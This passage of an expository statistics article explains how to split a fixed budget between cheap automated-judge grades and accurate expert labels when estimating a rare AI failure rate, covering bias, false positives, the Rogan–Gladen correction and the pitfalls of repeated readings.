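# Splitting a fixed measurement budget between many noisy and few accurate measurements

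## The choice and the two kinds of measurement error

Someone with a fixed budget who wants to estimate an average (such as the mean income in a city) or a rate (such as the share of a factory's parts that are defective) can usually buy many cheap measurements that are sometimes wrong, a few expensive ones that are nearly always right, or some of each. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists have worked on this choice for decades. It has become pressing in AI evaluation because developers can now grade a system's outputs very cheaply with an automated judge, which is a language model or classifier. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) frame the problem as getting the most accurate estimate within a budget. They point out that earlier methods for combining the two kinds of measurement took the ratio of expensive to cheap ones as given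 and offered no guidance on how to choose it.

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant and wants to know how often it fails, where a failure is a transcript that a careful expert would call unacceptable. In truth 0.1% of transcripts are failures, though the company doesn't know this. It can pay an expert to review a transcript, which yields an accurate label, a reading that everyone agrees to treat as the truth. Or it can run an automated judge, which yields a cheap grade for one hundredth of the price. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good transcripts. The company's budget buys 10,000 accurate labels, or 1,000,000 cheap grades, or any mixture that satisfies

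$$n + cN \le 10{,}000$$

where n is the number of accurate labels, N the number of cheap grades and c = 0.01 the price ratio, the price of a grade divided by the price of a label.

### What counts as a good estimate

The target is the failure rate, θ. If each failure scores 1 and each good transcript scores 0, the mean score is θ, so results about averages also apply to rates.

Treating the expert's label as the truth is a convention. Angelopoulos and colleagues define their target as the mean of the expensive rating, whether it comes from a human or a larger AI model. If the experts all make the same mistake, checking the judge against them will not reveal it.

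The error in an estimate from a sample has two components. One comes from chance, because a different random sample would have given a different estimate. The standard error is the typical distance between such estimates and their long-run average. For n independent readings it equals σ/√n, where σ, the standard deviation, is the typical distance of a single reading from the average of all readings (its square is the variance). For a yes/no quantity, σ = √(θ(1−θ)), so 10,000 accurate labels give the company a standard error of about 0.032 percentage points. This means it should expect to find ten failures, give or take three.

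The other component is bias, the gap between that long-run average and the truth. Bias does not shrink as one buys more readings of the same kind. A common way to score an estimate on both counts is the mean squared error:

$$\text{mean squared error} = (\text{standard error})^2 + (\text{bias})^2$$

Metrologists draw the same line for single instruments. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, or JCGM, which publishes the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant, or varies predictably, when one repeats a measurement. Random error, in JCGM's definition, varies unpredictably, and its average over many repeats is generally assumed to be zero. (Usage differs slightly on one word: for JCGM, "bias" means an estimate of the systematic error, while statisticians use it for the error itself.)

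The two kinds of measurement error behave differently. Suppose a kitchen scale's readings scatter with a standard deviation of 10 grams and are also 3 grams too high on average. Someone weighs the same bag of flour many times and averages the readings.

| Readings averaged | Standard error (g) | Bias (g) | Root of the mean squared error (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
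| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 3 | 3.0 |

Taking a hundred times as many readings cuts the random error by a factor of ten, the square root of a hundred, but leaves the 3-gram bias unchanged. After about a dozen readings the bias is already larger than the random error, and nearly all the money spent beyond the first hundred readings is wasted.

JCGM notes that one can correct for a known systematic error. If a scale reads 1,003 grams on average for a certified one-kilogram weight, its user can keep the scale and subtract 3 grams. A statistics textbook from Macmillan therefore goes a little too far when it says that reducing bias takes a better instrument.

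The same thing happens with yes/no grades. glide's *Cost estimates available*, a tutorial for a Python package, simulates an assistant that hallucinates (asserts things that are false) in 10% of conversations. Human annotators cost 10 dollars a conversation. A judge costs 5 cents, but the simulation is set up so that it flags only 5% of conversations. In a trial batch of 150 conversations, the human labels put the rate at 14.7%, nearly five points too high. An error of that size is ordinary bad luck, since the standard error with 150 labels is about 2.4 points, and more labels would tend to pull the figure back towards 10%. Having the judge grade all 8,150 conversations costs 408 dollars out of a budget of 6,000 and gives a standard error of only about 0.24 points, but the estimate centres on 5%. glide's developers conclude that "a tight interval around the wrong value is worse than a wide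 one." That depends on how wrong the value is, because an estimate with a small bias and a small standard error can easily be more accurate than an unbiased one with a large standard error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds an estimator on this tradeoff, accepting some bias for a lower variance when accurate labels are scarce. The judge-only figure is dangerous because its bias can't be detected from the grades alone.

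The choice of items can also introduce bias before any grading begins. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared two very large American surveys with official vaccination figures. By May 2021, the survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and the one with about 75,000 a week overestimated it by 14. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives the general theory of this selection error. His central identity assumes that the recorded answers are correct, and he sets wrong answers aside as a much harder problem. The company, by contrast, holds all its transcripts and can avoid selection error by sampling them at random, but its judge records wrong answers.

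### The errors of a yes/no grader

Four quantities describe a grader that says only "failure" or "fine". Its sensitivity, s, is the share of true failures that it flags, here 0.90. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of good items that it wrongly flags, here 0.01. (Many authors report specificity instead, which is 1 − f.) The flagged rate, q, is the share of all items that it flags:

$$q = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

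Youden's J is the difference s − f, which is 0.89 here. If the company spends its whole budget on the judge, it can expect these counts.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 900 caught | 100 missed | 1,000 |
| Good transcripts | 9,990 false alarms | 989,010 correctly passed | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags 1.089% of transcripts. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a raw count of verdicts estimates q, not θ. Here q is nearly eleven times θ, and only about one flag in twelve marks a real failure.

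This error is systematic even if the judge errs haphazardly, with no pattern in which good transcripts it flags. Haphazard errors on a scale cancel because some readings come out heavy and others light. But the judge can only err upwards on a good transcript, from 0 to 1, and downwards on a failure, from 1 to 0. With 999 good transcripts for every failure, the 100 misses offset very few of the 9,990 false alarms. Errors that are random for each item therefore bias the rate, except at the one failure rate where misses and false alarms balance (about 9% for this judge).

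Youden's J measures how well the grader separates failures from good items. A grader with J = 1 never errs, while one with J = 0 flags failures and good items at the same rate, so its grades carry no information about θ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes the extreme case of a judge that calls every response correct and so returns a perfect score whatever the true accuracy. The ordinary measure of a grader, the share of items it gets right, can be high even when J is zero. The company's judge is right on 98.99% of transcripts, but a grader that passed every transcript would have J = 0 and still be right on 99.9%.

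*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for choosing judges because its value doesn't depend on how common failures are and stays the same if good answers, rather than bad ones, are counted as the "positives". The second property is useful because much of the literature on judges counts correct answers. Although the formula doesn't include the failure rate, J can still vary between systems, because a judge can separate good answers from bad ones better for one system than for another. Fiedler tested two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, on two smaller language models' answers to exam-style questions. J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Grading exam answers differs from spotting failures in transcripts, but a J of 0.89 looks high compared with these figures.

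### What the money can buy

The company can spend on more items, on better readings of each item, or on learning about the judge's errors. The best split depends on which of these currently limits the estimate.

If the whole budget has gone to accurate labels, each reading is already as accurate as it will get, and the standard error of 0.032 points comes entirely from having looked at only 10,000 transcripts.

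If the budget has bought only cheap grades, grading more items will barely improve the result. With 1,000,000 grades, the standard error of the flagged rate is already about 0.010 percentage points, and a second million would only make the 1.089% figure more precise. More accurate grades might help, for example from a stronger judge model or a majority vote over several passes through each transcript. Repeated passes help only to the extent that the judge's errors are independent from pass to pass. A judge that mistakes every polite refusal for a failure will do so on the fifth pass too.

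Knowing the judge's errors serves the same purpose as the certified weight. Experts label some transcripts that the judge has also graded, and the company estimates s and f from the comparison, then uses them to calculate the failure rate from the flagged rate. But this takes accurate labels, which the judge was meant to save. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of such a corrected estimate into a part that comes from the number of grades and a part that comes from the human comparison. More grades shrink only the first part. On a benchmark of exam-style questions, only 6 of 56 pairings of a tested model with a judging model needed fewer human labels than having humans label a random sample of the answers. This calculation favors the judge because it treats the judge's grades as free and unlimited and leaves out the cost of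 finding enough right and wrong answers to compare. In one of the other 50 pairings, the judge was right 84% of the time, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as labeling a random sample.

These results come from models that get a sizable share of questions wrong (GPT-5.5, one of those tested, missed about a fifth), and they cover only one way of using a judge. But they show that a cheap grader with respectable accuracy is not necessarily good value.

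### Why a rare failure is harder

An estimate of a small number is useful only if its error is small relative to that number. In *Sample size calculation for prevalence studies using Scalex and ScalaR calculators*, Naing, Bin Nordin and colleagues (2022) give a rule of thumb for the margin of error in medical surveys. This margin is half the width of a 95% confidence interval (a range built so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges contain the truth), or about 1.96 standard errors. For conditions that affect between 10% and 90% of people, they recommend a margin of 2 to 5 percentage points. For conditions that affect below 10%, they recommend a quarter to a half of the expected rate, which is 0.025 to 0.05 points for a rate of 0.1%.

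Their formula for the required sample is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{d^2}$$

with d the margin of error. At θ = 0.1% the looser margin takes about 15,400 accurate labels and the tighter one about 61,400. The company can afford 10,000, which give a margin of 0.062 points, so even the purest use of its budget would rank as a preliminary study by this standard. (The formula itself gets rough when one expects only ten failures, but it gives the right order of size.) Estimating a rate near 50% to within 3 points would take fewer than 1,100 labels.

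*The methodology of population surveys of headache prevalence, burden and cost* explains that a rarer condition has a smaller margin of error in absolute terms but a larger one relative to its rate. The judge's false alarms are a bigger problem, because they hardly decrease as the condition becomes rarer.

| True failure rate | Standard error of 10,000 accurate labels (points) | Standard error as a share of the rate | False alarms per true failure, at f = 1% |
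|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 3% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 10% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 32% | 9.99 |

A false positive rate of 1% matters little when measuring something that half the population has, but when only 0.1% of transcripts contain a failure, it produces about ten false alarms for every real failure. A much better judge would still have this problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. The company also needs to know the judge's error rates precisely. If it believes that the false positive rate f is 0.9% when it is really 1%, it mistakes 999 false alarms in every million transcripts for real failures, when there are only 1,000 real failures to find.

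## More items or better readings when errors are random

If an instrument has no bias, or its user knows the bias exactly and can correct for it, only the standard error matters. The user then has to decide whether to spend the next dollar on measuring another item or on a better reading of one already in the sample.

### How many times to read each item

A reading can miss the population average because the item itself is unusual or because the instrument misread it. Let A be the variance among the items' true values (the item variance) and E the variance of a single reading around its item's true value (the reading variance). Someone who draws n items at random, reads each one k times with fresh errors each time and averages all the readings gets an estimate with variance

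$$\frac{1}{n}\left(A + \frac{E}{k}\right)$$

Extra readings shrink only the E term, while extra items shrink both.

The best k depends on prices. If it costs a to obtain an item and b to read it once, a budget of M buys n = M/(a + kb) items, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{(a+kb)(A+E/k)}{M} = \frac{aA + bE + kbA + aE/k}{M}$$

As k grows, kbA rises and aE/k falls. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

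$$k = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\times\frac{E}{A}}$$

Suppose a nurse's visit costs 48 dollars, each blood-pressure reading during the visit costs 1 dollar, and the variance within one person's readings is a third of the variance between people. Then k = √(48/3) = 4, so the nurse should take four readings per visit.

The company already holds its transcripts, so obtaining one costs almost nothing and the formula gives a k below 1. In practice, the company would grade a million different transcripts once each rather than half a million twice. This applies only while it has ungraded transcripts left. If it had only 200,000, grading each once would use a fifth of its budget, and it could spend the rest only on repeat readings or accurate labels.

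### Choosing between two instruments

With one reading per item, the variance for a given budget is proportional to the price per item (a + b) times the total variance (A + E). The instrument with the lower product gives the lower variance for the same budget, and the ratio of two instruments' products equals the ratio of their costs to reach the same standard error.

Suppose items have a variance of 1. A cheap instrument adds an error variance of 3 and costs 1 per reading, while an accurate one adds no error and costs 10. If the items are free, the products of cost and variance are 1 × 4 = 4 and 10 × 1 = 10, so the cheap instrument is much better even though three quarters of the variance in its readings is noise. If each item costs 5 to obtain, the products are 6 × 4 = 24 and 15 × 1 = 15, so the accurate instrument is better, because using it now costs only 2.5 times as much per item rather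 than 10 times.

Repeats recover much of the loss, provided that their errors are independent.

| Price of obtaining an item | Cheap instrument, one reading | Cheap instrument, best number of readings | Accurate instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 (one reading) | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 (two or three) | 12 |
| 5 | 24 | 15.75 (four) | 15 |
| 20 | 84 | 38.5 (eight) | 30 |

If each item is read once, the accurate instrument is better when an item costs more than 2. Taking the best number of readings per item raises that threshold to 4.

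### What a yes/no grade is worth

Yes/no errors don't average to zero, but a company that knows s and f can undo them. It solves the formula for the flagged rate to get θ = (q − f)/(s − f), which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction. Subtracting a known f leaves the variance alone, and dividing by J = s − f divides the variance by J². The corrected estimate from N cheap grades therefore has variance q(1−q)/(NJ²), while the estimate from n accurate labels has variance θ(1−θ)/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of labels that one grade replaces:

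$$\rho^2 = \frac{n}{N} = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)J^2}{q(1-q)}$$

This exchange rate equals ρ², the squared correlation between the grade and the truth, which is the share of the variation in the truth that the grade accounts for linearly. When items are free, cheap grades are the better choice whenever the price ratio c is below ρ².

For the company's judge, ρ² is about 0.073, so a grade provides about 7% as much information as a label and costs 1% as much. The budget that buys 10,000 labels therefore buys a million grades, which are as informative as about 73,000 labels. Buying grades instead of labels reduces the standard error from 0.032 percentage points to 0.012. The margin of error is about 0.023 points, which meets even the stricter of the two standards that Naing and colleagues recommend for rare conditions. These figures assume that the company knows the judge's error rates exactly,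 which no real company does.

The exchange rate depends on both the judge and how common failures are. A judge with s = 90% and f = 10% is clearly worse than the company's, but if 30% of transcripts were failures, each of its grades would be worth 0.60 of a label. The figures for the company's judge are as follows.

| True failure rate | Value of one cheap grade, in accurate labels |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
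| 10% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 0.073 |
| 0.01% | 0.008 |

When failures are much rarer than false alarms, false alarms cause nearly all the variation in the grades, and the value of a grade falls roughly in proportion to the failure rate. Below about one failure in 8,000 transcripts, a grade is worth less than its price of 0.01, and the company would do better to buy only labels, even if it knew s and f exactly.

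The price of items also matters. If the company had to produce each transcript specially, for instance by running the assistant through a long test task, accurate labels would be a better use of the budget than single grades once a transcript cost more than about 7% of the price of a label.

The formula for k assumes that the user averages the readings, but yes/no grades allow a better method when errors are independent. The company could run the judge twice and count a transcript as a failure only if both passes flag it. The combined sensitivity would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the combined false positive rate 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. A pair of grades would then be worth 0.72 of a label instead of 0.073, for twice the price of one grade. The second pass only needs to cover the flagged transcripts, which for a rare failure would add about 1% to the bill. Getting this much improvement for so little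 money depends on the second pass's errors really being independent of the first's.

### More items or more raters

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied the same choice with human raters in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from English into German and Chinese, with three professional translators rating every system's version of each of 181 documents. They then drew simulated studies from this pool and checked how often a repeat study preserved the order of every pair of systems that the first study had found significantly different. Rankings were consistently more stable when one translator rated each of n documents than when two translators rated each of n/2 documents.

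The formula for k predicts this result because another translated document costs little compared with a professional's time. The finding covers expert raters and the ranking of systems, and Riley and colleagues warn that the balance of noise may differ in other tasks.

Google researchers have since reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. They summarize *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which simulated two models and a pool of human raters on tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the humans, while model B's answers had added noise. For total budgets between 100 and 50,000 ratings, the simulation varied the number of responses per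 item from 1 to 500 and recorded when a statistical test could detect that A was better.

The outcome depended on how the researchers scored the models. One score, accuracy, was how often the model's most common answer to an item matched the humans' most common answer. Another, total variation, compares the full spread of answers, so a model that calls a comment toxic half the time does well if half of the raters also call it toxic. The table gives the smallest budget at which the test succeeded and the number of responses per item that worked best at that budget.

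| Data that the simulation imitated | Accuracy: ratings needed | Responses per item | Total variation: ratings needed | Responses per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 (tweets about work, 5 categories) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
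| JobsQ3 (tweets about work, 12 categories) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two responses per item were best in four of the five cases, in line with Riley and colleagues. The exception has twelve possible answers, and finding the most common one takes many responses. Total variation also needs many responses per item. It is a distance and can't be negative, so noise in an item's estimated spread of answers inflates it on average. These errors don't cancel across items, and only more responses per item reduce them.

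Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found a similar pattern for numerical ratings. They scored models by the distance between average responses, and as many as 100 responses per item could be better than fewer at the same total budget.

The very high numbers in the table are somewhat suspect. A thousand ratings at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per tweet cover one. So few items can be enough in the simulation because it adds noise to model B's answers on every item. A real model may be worse only on certain kinds of comments, which a sample of eight could easily miss. Pandita and colleagues say they had no budget to check their results on newly collected data. Their recommendation also changes with the statistical tool. For total variation on DICES, the clearest test result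 came at 80 responses per item, but the narrowest confidence interval came at 7.

The advice for a failure rate still holds, because the rate is an average over items, and a wrong reading on one transcript can offset a wrong reading on another. The number of raters needs separate consideration only when people disagree about what counts as a failure.

### Repeated testing in epidemiology

Epidemiologists often find it worthwhile to test the same person more than once, partly because reaching a person costs more than testing a transcript and partly because they can also learn about the test from the repeat results.

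The first reason applies to parasite surveys. Health workers check whether a deworming drug still works by counting worm eggs in people's stool before and after treatment. *Survey Design to Monitor Drug Efficacy* (Coffeng, Levecke and colleagues, 2021) simulated several designs, each with a budget of 1,200 units. One unit pays for collecting a stool sample and examining one slide from it, while a second slide from the same sample costs only about 0.62 units.

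| Tests before treatment | Tests after treatment | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| One slide | One slide | 600 |
| One slide | Two samples, one slide each | 400 |
| One slide | One sample, two slides | 457 |

Both designs with a second reading gave more precise estimates than the 600-person design when the drug removed at least 60% of the eggs, especially where infection was rare. A second slide before treatment did not help. An effective drug leaves few eggs to count, so chance probably makes up a larger part of each count after treatment than before, which raises the reading variance at the stage when the extra slide is taken. The researchers based the simulation's estimates of how much egg counts vary on their experience rather than on field data, and they say the best design depends on those estimates.

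Coffeng and colleagues also tested the World Health Organization's recommended method, which saves money by retesting only people whose first slide showed eggs. Many people selected this way just happened to have a high count that day, so the group's average count tends to fall afterwards even without treatment. Where infection was rare, an almost useless drug could appear to remove 60% of the eggs. Taking a fresh sample before treatment eliminated the bias, provided the analysts discarded the slide used for selection. The same bias arises when someone picks out transcripts with alarming scores, reruns the judge on them and averages the old scores with the new.

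*Occupancy modeling and resampling overcomes low test sensitivity* (Sanderlin, Golding and colleagues, 2021) uses repeated tests to estimate how often a test misses an infection. The researchers borrowed the method from ecologists, who count rare animals by visiting a site several times to learn how often observers overlook an animal that is there. They simulated a county of 25,000 people, a $5 rapid test that detects 30% of coronavirus infections and a $100 laboratory test that detects 78%. The best of the designs they compared was to sample 1% of the population and test each person five times.

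Five tests per person was best because the analysts did not know the test's sensitivity and had to estimate it from people who tested positive on some tests and negative on others. If they had known it, spreading the tests over more people would have been better. In a population with 1% infected, 250 rapid tests on 250 people are worth about 75 perfect tests. The same 250 tests on 50 people are worth only about 42, because far fewer people are tested and five tests each still catch only 83% of infections.

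Even with the sensitivity unknown, testing 50 people five times reduced the relative error by only 2.2% compared with testing 250 people once. The simulation also assumed that the tests never give false positives, which removes the main difficulty in measuring something rare. Sanderlin and colleagues conclude that repeated rapid tests match the laboratory test even at a prevalence of 0.1%, but the relative error there was about 100 for both, which by the formula in their paper means a hundred times the true rate. Even if the figure is a percentage, the error is as large as the true rate, so neither test can measure a prevalence that low.

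*The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* does allow for false positives. In it, Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues (2012) propose running the same imperfect test twice and estimating its error rate from the disagreements, without using a perfect test. Suppose the test is right with probability e for sick and healthy people alike, and its two results err independently. The results disagree with probability 2e(1−e), however common the disease is. For example, two runs of a test that is right 95% of the time disagree on 9.5% of people. Researchers can therefore calculate e from the disagreement rate and use it to correct the prevalence estimate.

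In their example, the cheap test costs 1 dollar, a perfect test costs 100 dollars, the prevalence is 1% and the budget is 10,000 dollars. This budget covers 5,000 people if everyone takes the cheap test twice, or about 800 if everyone takes it once and about 11.5% also take the perfect test. The repeat design has a standard error 2.78 times smaller, so the other design would need nearly eight times the money to match it. At a price ratio of 5 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, the repeat design is slightly worse. A third test of each person added little in a preliminary analysis. Bekmetjev and colleagues point out that neither design is needed if the error rates are already known.

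The method is unreliable in the cases where the company would want to use it. In the worst simulated case, with 1,000 people and a test that is right 80% of the time, it estimated a true prevalence of 0.1% as 3.0% on average. Using the method also requires knowing in advance how the test's accuracy on sick people relates to its accuracy on healthy people. The researchers assumed the two were equal when they applied the method to blood-typing data from Hiroshima, and they estimated both at 99.8%. An earlier analysis of the same data had put one of them between 95.7% and 99.3%.

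### Errors that come back on every pass

Repeating a measurement helps when the repeats have independent errors, but there is little reason to expect this from an automated judge. A second pass uses the same model, instructions and transcript. Only the random choice of words in the judge's reasoning changes, and a user can turn that off. Agreement between passes therefore shows that the judge is consistent but is no evidence that it is right.

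It helps to divide the reading error into three parts. One part is new on each pass, with variance E. Another, with variance S, stays the same whenever the judge rereads an item but differs from item to item. The last is a bias common to all items. The mean squared error of the average is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(A + S + \frac{E}{k}\right) + \text{bias}^2$$

Repeats shrink only E, while more items also shrink A and S. Nothing the judge does shrinks the bias. The best number of repeats becomes √(aE/(b(A+S))), which is lower than before. In the earlier example with items that cost 5, if two thirds of the cheap instrument's error variance recurs on every reading, its lowest product rises from 15.75, with four readings per item, to 24, with one. The accurate instrument, at 15, is then clearly better.

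For the company's judge, recurring errors do the most damage to the second look at flagged transcripts. If errors were independent, the second look would cut the false alarms in a million transcripts from 9,990 to about 100. If half of the false alarms recur, about 5,000 remain, five times the number of real failures. Bekmetjev and colleagues' method goes wrong in the same way, because it treats agreement between repeats as accuracy. Assuming, as the method does, that the judge is equally accurate on failures and good transcripts, it would estimate the company's failure rate at 0.08% with independent errors, close to the true 0.1%. If half of the false alarms recur, the estimate rises to 0.58%. Bekmetjev and colleagues call independence crucial and warn that without it, repeats misclassify the same people "time after time".

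A related problem arises when one human rater's habits affect many items. In the translation study, one rater could call a mistake minor and another could call it major. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of such habits. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated every comment in a batch of 20. When the simulation drew new raters for each comment, 500 ratings were enough to tell two models apart by accuracy, but it took 2,500 when the batches and their raters were kept together. Treating the ratings as independent had made the data look five times as informative as they were. The problem is more extreme for a company with one judge, since a single rater produces all of its million grades.

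### Sending more queries where the judge wavers

Some recent algorithms vary the number of repeats from item to item. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) observe that when an LLM judge scores the same answer several times, its scores may be nearly identical for a sum but vary widely for advice on leadership. Their algorithm sends each new query to the answer with the largest σᵢ²/nᵢ, where σᵢ² is the variance of the judge's scores for answer i and nᵢ is the number of queries already made for it. Each answer's share of the budget ends up proportional to its variance. Because the variances aren't known in advance, a practical version first queries every answer a few times and then uses cautious upper estimates of the variances. On two public collections of rated answers, they report the same error as the closest practical alternative with almost half the queries.

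The algorithm minimizes the largest error on any single answer. That suits someone who needs a reliable score for each answer, but estimating an average calls for a different split. Suppose two answers have score variances of 1 and 9, and there are 100 queries to spend. The algorithm gives them 10 and 90 queries, and the average of the two scores has a variance of 0.05. Splitting the queries 25 to 75, in proportion to the standard deviations, reduces it to 0.04. Even then, a company with plenty of ungraded transcripts would learn more about its failure rate by grading new ones.

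The algorithm also assumes the judge's noise has a mean of zero, so averaging enough queries would give an answer's true score. Saha and colleagues report that their averages correlated better with human ratings, as one would expect from removing random noise. But a judge that scored every answer a point too high could show the same improvement.

For the company, this assumption matters more than the details of the algorithm. If the judge flags a good transcript on every pass, the variance is zero, so a rule based on variance will spend almost none of the budget on that transcript after the first few queries. A similar problem would arise if the company used the rule to choose among several judges, by sending each query to the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. The rule would favor a cheap judge that always gave the same wrong answer, because its variance would be zero.

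## Why a one-sided error defeats a large sample

A large sample doesn't reveal a judge's consistent errors either. From its million cheap grades, the company would calculate a 95% interval of 1.07% to 1.11% for a failure rate that is really 0.1%.

### The bias of a raw count

The bias is the flagged rate minus the failure rate. Writing out the flagged rate gives

$$\text{bias} = s\theta + f(1-\theta) - \theta = f - (1 - s + f)\,\theta$$

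For the company's judge, the bias is 0.01 − 0.11 × 0.001 = 0.00989, or 0.989 percentage points, about 95 times the standard error with a million grades. The standard error falls below the bias after about 110 grades, which cost little more than one accurate label. With 1,000 grades, the interval contains the true rate in about 4% of samples, and with a million it practically never does.

Eleven accurate labels have a slightly smaller root mean squared error than the million grades (0.95 points versus 0.99). Reporting zero without looking at any transcript gives a smaller error than either, 0.1 points.

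Misses lower the flagged rate by (1 − s)θ, which is never more than θ, while false alarms raise it by f(1 − θ), which stays close to f even when failures are very rare. A more sensitive judge would therefore not reduce the bias. Raising s from 90% to 100% would increase it from 0.989 to 0.999 points, because the misses offset a few of the false alarms. Halving f would roughly halve the bias.

The raw count is not much better for tracking trends. If failures doubled to 0.2%, the flagged rate would rise only from 1.089% to 1.178%. A million grades before and after are enough to detect that rise, but the flagged rate would rise by about the same amount if failures had stayed at 0.1% and the false positive rate had risen from 1% to 1.09%.

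### Errors that cancel at one failure rate

The bias is zero when θ = f/(1 − s + f). The raw count is too high when θ is below that value and too low when θ is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* illustrates this with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of any model that is right more often.

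Suppose the company finds a much stricter judge, with the same sensitivity of 90% but a false positive rate of only 0.01%. Its misses and false alarms cancel out at a failure rate of 0.0999%, almost exactly the true rate. In a million transcripts it misses 100 failures and raises 100 false alarms, so its raw count is right. Anyone who checked that count against a careful human one would conclude that the judge needs no correction, but the count would be wrong if the failure rate changed.

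| True failure rate | Flagged rate, company's judge (f = 1%) | Flagged rate, stricter judge (f = 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.019% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.100% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 0.91% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9.0% |

If the company fixed a bug and cut failures tenfold, to 0.01%, the stricter judge's measured rate would still be nearly twice the true rate. Checking the total on one batch therefore doesn't show that the raw count will be accurate on the next. To determine that, the company has to know s and f separately.

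### Deriving the correction and its variance

In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen called the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of how common a disease is and gave the adjustment that now bears their names. Plotted against the failure rate, the flagged rate is a straight line. It starts at f when there are no failures, ends at s when everything is a failure, and has a slope of J:

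$$q = f + (s-f)\,\theta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

For the company, the correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.001, which is correct. The correction fails if s equals f, because the line is then flat and the denominator is zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes.

Knowing the errors well matters more than having few of them. Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos (2000), in *Bayesian sample size determination for estimating binomial parameters from data subject to misclassification*, point out that a test known to be wrong every time is as informative as a perfect one, since its user can reverse the results. A test known only to be right at least 99% of the time leaves more uncertainty.

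In practice the company estimates q from the grades, and s and f from calibration labels, which are accurate labels on transcripts that the judge has also graded. Small errors in these estimates carry through to the result as follows:

- Overestimating q by a small amount δ raises the corrected rate by δ/J.
- Overestimating f by δ lowers it by (1 − θ)δ/J.
- Overestimating s by δ lowers it by θδ/J.

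If the three estimates are independent, their variances add once each is multiplied by the square of its effect. With N grades, n₀ labeled good transcripts and n₁ labeled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{n_1}\right]$$

When the failure is rare, the third term is tiny because it is multiplied by θ², while the middle term, the uncertainty about the false positive rate, is multiplied by nearly 1.

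Users of the correction also need an interval that allows for all three sources of error. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020) found that traditional intervals contained the true prevalence much too rarely, while a Bayesian method and Lang and Reiczigel's 2014 interval both performed as intended. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the Lang and Reiczigel interval, which adds a few imaginary results to each count so that estimates from small samples don't look too certain.

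### What it costs to know the judge's errors

Suppose the company spends half its budget on 500,000 grades and half on 5,000 calibration labels, drawn at random from its transcripts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the large-sample variance for this design, in which n₀ is about (1 − θ)n and n₁ is about θn. The resulting standard error is 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate itself. If the company ignored the judge and counted the failures among the same 5,000 labels, the standard error would be 0.045 percentage points.

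The calibration sample should contain about 50 false alarms, give or take seven. That pins the false positive rate down to 1%, give or take 0.14 points, but the true failures add only 0.089 points to the flagged rate. The uncertainty about f is thus larger than the signal the company is looking for, and it accounts for 98% of the variance. In about a quarter of samples the estimated false positive rate would exceed the flagged rate, and the corrected failure rate would be negative. (The usual remedy is to report zero.)

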